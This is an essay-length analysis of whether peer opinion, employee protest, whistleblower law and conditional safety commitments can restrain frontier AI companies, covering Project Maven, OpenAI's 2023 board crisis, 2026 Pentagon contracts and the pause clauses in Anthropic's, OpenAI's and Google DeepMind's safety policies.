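In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and false news. Many machine learning researchers criticized the decision, and a good number of them thought worse of the company for it. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and others objected that they could not check its results. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model that November.

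Outsiders also struggle to reward restraint because they can't tell why a company is holding something back. A company might delay a paper for six months to protect the public from a dangerous method or to protect its profits from a useful one becoming known to competitors. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found that a strong majority wanted institutions to review research for possible harm before publishing it. To outsiders, such a review would look much like the one that DeepMind's researchers complained about.

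Economists could measure esteem for restraint with a version of Stern's method, by comparing the salaries that AI researchers with several job offers were offered by companies that had made and kept different safety commitments. If researchers accepted less money from the more cautious employer, restraint would have a price in the labor market, just as publishing does. No such study seems to exist. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to isolate the effect of their safety commitments, a problem Stern's study didn't face.

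### What AI researchers agree on

In the 1974 letter, biologists asked colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment. AI researchers have expressed plenty of concern about risk but have not reached comparable agreement about which work should stop.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in late 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Around 70 per cent thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

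The researchers surveyed disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, about 38 per cent a faster rate, and the rest the current rate. A company that went ahead during a pause could have expected roughly as many researchers to approve as to condemn it. The response rate was only about 15 per cent, and opinions may have changed since 2023 as the models have become much more capable.

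*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey, in which 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Such a small sample can't represent the field, and someone can be concerned about a risk without thinking that anyone should stop work. Researchers can respond to the danger by doing safety research without giving anything up, which may explain why it is so much more popular than slowing down.

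Disagreement among machine learning researchers is a separate problem from secrecy, and more openness would not solve it. Biologists in 1975 also disagreed, but about specific experiments, and they could vote on a written list of precautions.

### Colleagues, journalists and the public

Researchers inside a company can see much of the work that academic peers can't. They also have the expertise to judge it, and most people want their colleagues' respect. But a company can hire people who agree with its plans, so its researchers may admire one another for speed in a way that outside scientists would not. Employees who object can sign petitions, resign or talk to reporters.

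Journalists have been important in nearly every case of rule-breaking so far, including the insulin clones, Cline's patients and the trees on the Oakland roof. Greenberg, who had reported on science since 1961, thought shame and embarrassment were underrated as "forces for good behavior in scientific affairs". He also noticed that complaints about commercial science kept repeating the same few shocking stories, some of them old. Press coverage may therefore deter companies from dramatic breaches but have little effect on dull but serious ones, such as training a model slightly larger than an agreed limit.

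Publicity has worked best when an institution could respond by making a rule. In the 1990s Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop scientists at UCSF from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug was no better than cheaper versions. After a similar case, the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals banned contracts that let sponsors suppress results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that most American and Canadian research universities now limit how long a sponsor can delay publication, usually to less than six months. A company negotiating with a university has to accept such terms or fund research elsewhere, but no comparable institution negotiates with a frontier AI company on behalf of its own researchers.

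The Harvard group was less confident that shame would restrain scientists. It argued in Issues in Science and Technology that academic norms alone had failed to control conflicts of interest, because scientists actively resisted stricter limits on their dealings with companies. In 1998, only 12 per cent of the conflict-of-interest policies at 100 leading universities specified how long a researcher could delay publication. If professors would not impose strict rules on themselves when universities provided most of their pay, we should not expect norms to do much to restrain researchers paid entirely by a company.

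The public is a larger audience than a scientist's peers and has more power over a company, since it includes customers and voters. But it is less able to judge technical questions. A professor might recognize that an experiment was reckless before anything went wrong, whereas most customers would find out afterward.

### Recruitment as a channel for peer opinion

Managers who don't care what academics think may still have to hire people who do. If researchers disapprove of a company, some will refuse to work there and others will ask for more money. This gives the company a financial reason to change its conduct if it can't easily replace them and its managers understand why they are losing candidates.

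Suppose a company employs 500 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and a reputation for recklessness forces it to pay them 20 per cent more, which adds $100 million a year. If the company expects to earn an extra $1 billion by refusing to pause, it will pay the higher salaries and go ahead. A 20 per cent premium is about as large as the discount in Stern's study, so even quite strong disapproval might not be enough to make a company pause when the market is this valuable.

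Refusals would be more effective if no salary could overcome them. Sauermann and Roach found some scientists who would not give up publishing at virtually any price, and some AI researchers may feel as strongly about safety. If 25 of the 500 won't work for the company at any salary, its loss depends on how hard they are to replace. It may lose far more than $100 million if they include the few people who know how to train its largest models, but almost nothing if it can easily replace them.

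Apple is a fairly clear example of recruitment changing a company's policy. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that Apple's secrecy discouraged AI researchers from working there. The next year Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to direct its AI research, and that December he announced at a major conference that its researchers would be allowed to publish. Apple was behind its rivals in machine learning at the time and badly needed to hire. Genentech had made the same concession in the 1970s, when Boyer insisted that its scientists be able to publish.

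Both companies made concessions on publishing, which helps researchers build their reputations, but neither gave up a product or waited for a competitor. DeepMind's stricter rules in 2025 show that a company can reverse such a concession once it has more to lose by sharing its methods, even while it still competes for staff.

The evidence that recruits prefer cautious companies is weaker. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment data, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Some may have moved because Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-conscious company. The figures can't show whether they did, because Anthropic was also growing quickly and recruits could hope to become rich from its shares.

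Because companies need to recruit, they also give the most weight to the opinions of the people they are competing to hire. A few dozen leading researchers could probably make a frontier company reconsider a decision if they all refused to help carry it out. An ordinary professor who disapproves has much less influence, unless her best students listen to her before choosing an employer.

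## Employee pressure at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

An AI company still depends on its researchers after hiring them, so they may be able to restrain it from inside. In 2018 Google's staff helped end a military contract. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate a chief executive it had dismissed. But in 2026 petitions and resignations did not stop Google's much broader military agreement.

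### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted machine learning software that would pick out people, vehicles and other objects. Google won a contract through an intermediary that September, and many Google employees learned of the contract only in late February 2018, shortly before the press did.

Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty signed. Gizmodo (2018) reported in May 2018 that about a dozen employees had resigned, including one who left because they could no longer recommend Google to anyone. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

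On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She didn't separate the staff's objections from the bad publicity in her explanation, and the two were connected because employees were talking to reporters.

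Google gave up very little revenue by dropping Maven. Executives had described it as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of about $111 billion. Google was competing hard for machine learning researchers, so it could easily have lost more by keeping the contract than by dropping it.

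The employees got only part of what they asked for. Google finished the 18-month contract and did not rule out other military work. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to develop weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people.

### Who took over the work

Other companies carried on with Maven. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. After Google left, another company maintained its algorithms for the Pentagon until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were also willing suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company whose Pentagon business had been fading, built the project's main software platform. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's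 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Whether the protest failed depends on its aim. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and Google could meet that demand on its own. Keeping machine learning out of drone targeting would have required every capable contractor to agree, which the petition couldn't bring about.

The protest may have delayed Maven. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not held the project back. He had an obvious interest in defending the project, and nobody can test the claim. More than half of the software's detections in its first trials were wrong.

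Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven years. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company had removed both this promise and one not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) dates the change to February 2025. In a blog post, Google executives defended the new principles partly by arguing that democracies should lead in AI during a global competition. The 2018 protest had changed Google's policy but had given employees no say over who could reverse the change.

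### OpenAI's board and staff, November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Formally, it could halt the company's work even if that reduced profits. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

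Three days later Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire Altman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft said it would match their pay. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

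OpenAI's staff would still have had access to chips at Microsoft, which also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. The board could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't prevent the whole team from rebuilding its work elsewhere. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But destroying the company would have done little to restrain the research if Microsoft had then hired the same people to continue it.

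In principle, 700 employees could use the same threat to demand a pause, but it would work less well because rivals compete to hire people who want to build AI faster. Employees who want a project stopped can also move to a rival, but they may then help the rival do the same project. To avoid this, they would have to leave frontier work altogether or find a company that had also agreed to stop, which makes their threat harder to carry out.

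The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could rarely sell their shares. Before his dismissal, they had been about to sell some in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone with shares worth $1 million at that price could expect cash soon if the company survived, and perhaps nothing if it collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

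This doesn't prove that employees signed for the money. Many admired Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. That December, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft. If so, concern for colleagues' esteem was a strong influence inside OpenAI that weekend, but it favored reversing the board's decision.

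### What the dispute was about

The evidence is mixed on whether the dismissal was, as commentators often describe it, an attempt by cautious directors to slow down a reckless company. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024.

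That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a different emphasis, saying that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Testifying in a lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

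These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't supervise safety, even if they have no particular danger in mind. But none of the accounts shows that the board had ordered a halt to a project. The staff therefore defeated the body that could have imposed restraint, but they did not overturn a moratorium.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares, which employees have already earned by staying long enough.

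OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees already held if they refused to sign an agreement to stay silent. Companies commonly offer departing staff extra money for their silence instead, so those who refuse are no worse off than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales, so even those who kept their shares might have been unable to sell them.

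Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet, and nobody knows how many warnings it prevented, if any. He also said he had been unaware of the clause, although Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares.

Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise. It later said they could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

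Speaking out seems to have become easier after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a court brief against the company's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had dropped the clause quickly after public embarrassment, probably because it lost little by doing so and because the clause was hard to defend to anyone it wanted to hire.

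### California's protection for whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

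The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it protects employees who report a violation. An employee could therefore tell the state's attorney general that the company had violated its safety framework. This partly solves the problem that outsiders can't see a breach.

However, the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, which leaves out many researchers. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the act offers little protection to an employee who objects to a lawful military contract.

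### The military contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires defense contractors to remove its models from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting their competitor, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

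OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in February, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Some employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Only part of the contract was public, so it is hard to know how much protection the protest won, and the boycott may have mattered as much as the employees' objections.

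Google employees tried to prevent a deal before the company signed it. In April, more than 600 wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work because the company could not see how the military used its models. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reported that many of them worked at DeepMind. According to one DeepMind researcher, the number of signatories eventually reached about 1,000, or roughly 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's staff.

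Google signed before the end of the month. Its contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But lawyers told Fortune that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

### Why Google's staff had less influence than in 2018

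Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which made it harder for employees to organize. The company had fired employees in 2024 for protesting Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

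Google's managers could also point out that rivals had already agreed. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies in its agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). By refusing, Google would have risked the treatment Anthropic was receiving, which could have cost far more than one contract.

The product had also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt software to drone video, so employees could refuse that work. In 2026 Google was supplying Gemini, a general-purpose model that its researchers had already built for other reasons. Refusing to work on the military contract would have withheld little from the Pentagon, because anyone who improved Gemini also improved what the Pentagon received.

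Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried instead to use the influence of one person, Dean, who co-led the Gemini project. Turner thought Dean could stop the deal or force restrictions into it by threatening to leave. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge never to support the development of autonomous weapons. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to fight, according to one version of Turner's account, published in the turntrout newsletter.

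Dean signed the brief for Anthropic, but Turner doesn't think he used his position to stop Google's own deal. In an article for Transformer, Turner wrote that he learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal, because the company never announced it internally. This is one man's account of private conversations, and Dean may have done more than Turner knew. The account also doesn't show that a threat from Google's most valuable researchers would have failed, since no group of them is known to have made one.

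### Resignations in protest

Turner resigned in June 2026 and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left in June over the same contracts. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch complained that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it reviews government contracts under its policies and protects employees who raise concerns. There is no sign that these departures changed the contract.

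Liguori had worked on routing electricity through power grids, so her departure did not directly take anyone off the military project. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she first stopped work briefly by combining sick leave with holiday. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she later concluded employees should have gone on strike, and it also describes a union drive at DeepMind in London. A strike withdraws many people's work at once and leaves them in a position to bargain, whereas a resignation removes one objector, whom the company can usually replace.

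Researchers have also resigned over the general direction of AI development. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved his team and soon afterward, possibly in response to the criticism, created a safety committee whose members included Altman. But Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure also moved an experienced researcher from one frontier company to another.

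Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been there four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but had criticized that company too.

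Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The statements are compatible if he objected to racing toward such powerful systems at all, even carefully. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he called for companies to coordinate and suggested they might need to pause improvements temporarily. Employees had already discussed the pace of development in a letter that July.

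Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). So a senior employee could agree with the warning in public and keep working there. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, but no project is known to have stopped because of it.

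### How the outcomes compare

| Episode | What staff wanted | Their main leverage | What changed | Did a rival do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No military work | Bad publicity and scarce skills | Maven contract lapsed; weapons pledge until 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman's return | Nearly all could move to Microsoft | Altman returned; most of the board left | Microsoft offered to |
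| OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticize | Public embarrassment | Company dropped the threat to vested shares | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Limits on military use | Dissent and a customer boycott | Company promised to renegotiate parts | Others also signed |
| Google, 2026 | No classified military work | Petitions and resignations | No known change to the contract | Others had already signed |
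| Coxon, 2026 | Coordination and perhaps a pause | Publicity | No known halt to a project | Rivals continued |

The number of employees who objected only partly explains these outcomes. Google gave way in 2018 when fewer than 5 per cent of its employees asked it to give up a small contract. At OpenAI, about nine-tenths of the staff opposed the board, and they could have left together for another employer. Neither episode shows whether employees could make a frontier company give up its main product for a year. That would cost the company far more and might also reduce the value of the employees' own shares.

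Staff have been most successful when their employer could grant the request on its own. OpenAI, for example, didn't need Google's consent to let former employees speak. But if the goal is to stop a kind of work everywhere, one company's refusal sends the customer elsewhere and may weaken later refusals. Anthropic's Claude had been the only frontier model available on the classified networks that Maven's software used, and the Pentagon found it difficult to replace quickly. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge of Pentagon technology, as promising that the department would never again depend on a single model.

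## AI company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Google's employees could end the company's part in Maven but couldn't stop other companies from taking over the work. Managers face the same difficulty when they promise to hold back a dangerous AI model, because a rival may build one anyway. Several frontier AI companies have therefore made commitments that depend on what their rivals do.

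### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its April 2018 charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

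In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It was then a small nonprofit and would have given up far less by stepping aside than after it took billions of dollars from Microsoft. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise in 2023 as part of a structure meant to discourage racing. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, so it could avoid the obligation by judging every rival too careless or too far from AGI.

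Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise. The 2018 charter was still on the company's website that June, so OpenAI may have left the promise out without formally withdrawing it.

### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

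The signatories attached no condition about rivals to this promise. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and nobody could penalize a company that went ahead. Alibaba, one of the three most prolific developers of notable models in 2025, did not sign. The companies also agreed to publish detailed safety frameworks, some of which included conditions about rivals.

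### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the October 2024 revision as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

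People have since argued about whether Anthropic ever promised to pause alone. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader conceded that an earlier essay about such commitments had not explicitly mentioned a unilateral pause. But the reader thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where other companies kept going. Anthropic supports this reading when it writes that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That slightly overstates the old promise, because Anthropic had said in a footnote to version 2 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

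Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made this kind of reasoning central to the policy, where before it had been in a footnote. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

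Anthropic says it changed the policy because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened when it changed the policy, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

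### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research and development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year from extra computing power and better methods combined, they would improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 at double the pace.

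Once Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, its promise depends on what it knows about its competitors. These are the terms in version 3.4, of July 2026:

| What Anthropic knows about rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
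| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

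Anthropic lists only the first three situations, so the last row is an inference from the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic must also meet procedural requirements if it decides to go ahead largely because its own models add little to the danger that rivals already create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report behind the decision. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

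Version 3.4 also made the promise somewhat harder to trigger. Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which a steady pace would not indicate.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

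In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

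Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025. It said that some precautions benefit society much less if only one company takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other relevant organizations adopted similar rules. It did not say how many would have to do so or which precautions it might drop.

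OpenAI's condition is the easiest to check, because releases are public and outsiders can test whether a released model's safeguards work. Anthropic has to judge what its competitors will soon build. Without good evidence about its rivals, Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply, whereas OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system.

### How a lead limits a pause

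Suppose company A is L months ahead of company B and both progress at the same speed. If A pauses for a months and B pauses for b months, A's lead afterward is L − a + b.

| A's lead at the start | A's pause | B's pause | A's position afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | None | 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | 6 months | None | Level |
| 6 months | 8 months | None | 2 months behind |
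| None | 1 month | None | 1 month behind |
| None | 6 months | 6 months | Level |

Anthropic promises more restraint when it is in the lead and stops promising it when the lead is gone. This is because a company that is six months ahead can pause for almost six months and still be in front, while one that is level with its rival falls behind on the first day of a pause.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the gap between American AI companies seldom exceeds a few months and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. A company that pauses keeps its lead only until the nearest rival that is still working catches up. If company A is two months ahead of company B and eight months ahead of company C, A can pause alone for just under two months. If B pauses as well,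 both can pause for almost six months before C catches up with B.

A lead also runs out sooner if the rival speeds up. A rival that doubles its pace needs only three months to make the progress that used to take it six. Anthropic's promise to delay may take effect only after AI has greatly accelerated research. If its competitors' research has accelerated too, a lead that looked comfortable beforehand could disappear quickly.

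### How beliefs about the rival decide the result

Now suppose that A and B are level and each would most like them both to pause. Each gives that outcome a score of 3. Going ahead while the other pauses scores 2, both going ahead scores 1, and pausing alone scores 0.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. If A pauses, its expected score is 3q. If A goes ahead, its expected score is 2q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q. Pausing is better for A when 3q is greater than 1 + q, which means q is greater than one half.

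If each company thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to pause, pausing scores 1.8 and going ahead scores 1.6, so both pause. If each puts the chance at 40 per cent, pausing scores 1.2 and going ahead scores 1.4, so both go ahead. The companies want the same things in both cases. A promise to pause if the other does is consistent with either result, and it helps only if it makes the other company more confident that the company making the promise will pause.

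More trust would not help if each company valued winning above a shared pause. Suppose going ahead alone scores 4 instead of 2. A's expected score from going ahead is then 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always one point more than its expected score from pausing. Only a penalty for going ahead, or a reward for pausing, would change its decision.

It isn't clear which version describes the real companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He does want to slow down, but his objection suggests that a pause among American companies alone would not score a 3 for him, however much he trusted OpenAI.

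### Honesty about competition, or a standard set by the least careful

The best defense of conditional commitments is that an unconditional promise may be false. If a company promises to maintain a pause but expects to abandon it after falling behind, it misleads its staff, its rivals and the government. If it states the condition, everyone knows what would have to change for it to stop. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

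Critics reply that the new policy gives up the promise that made the old one valuable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode questioned Anthropic's intentions partly because version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including holding back a model called Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

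Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but they don't replace the old promise. A rival deciding whether to pause needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and a company that decides case by case can't say in advance.

Amodei also argues that careful companies make others more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, though it fits with Apple's decision to attract AI researchers by letting them publish. Rivals are more likely to copy a precaution that takes little time or money than one that delays them by months. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

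The critics seem right about the effect of the wording. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if every competitor at the frontier is careful, so a single reckless company would release it. OpenAI's clause has a milder version of the same problem, since it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, but not much stronger. If five companies each added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each could truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

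A company could make its conditional commitment more specific by stating which rivals must agree, how long it would then pause and what evidence it would accept. None of these three companies has done so in its safety policy.

### Who can tell whether a condition has been met

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations in its policy applies. Its competitors conceal their unreleased models, and "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a comparable one is particularly hard to get. A company with a lead might never delay, because it couldn't prove to itself that it was ahead.

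Outsiders have even less information. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) describes a review of part of that report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

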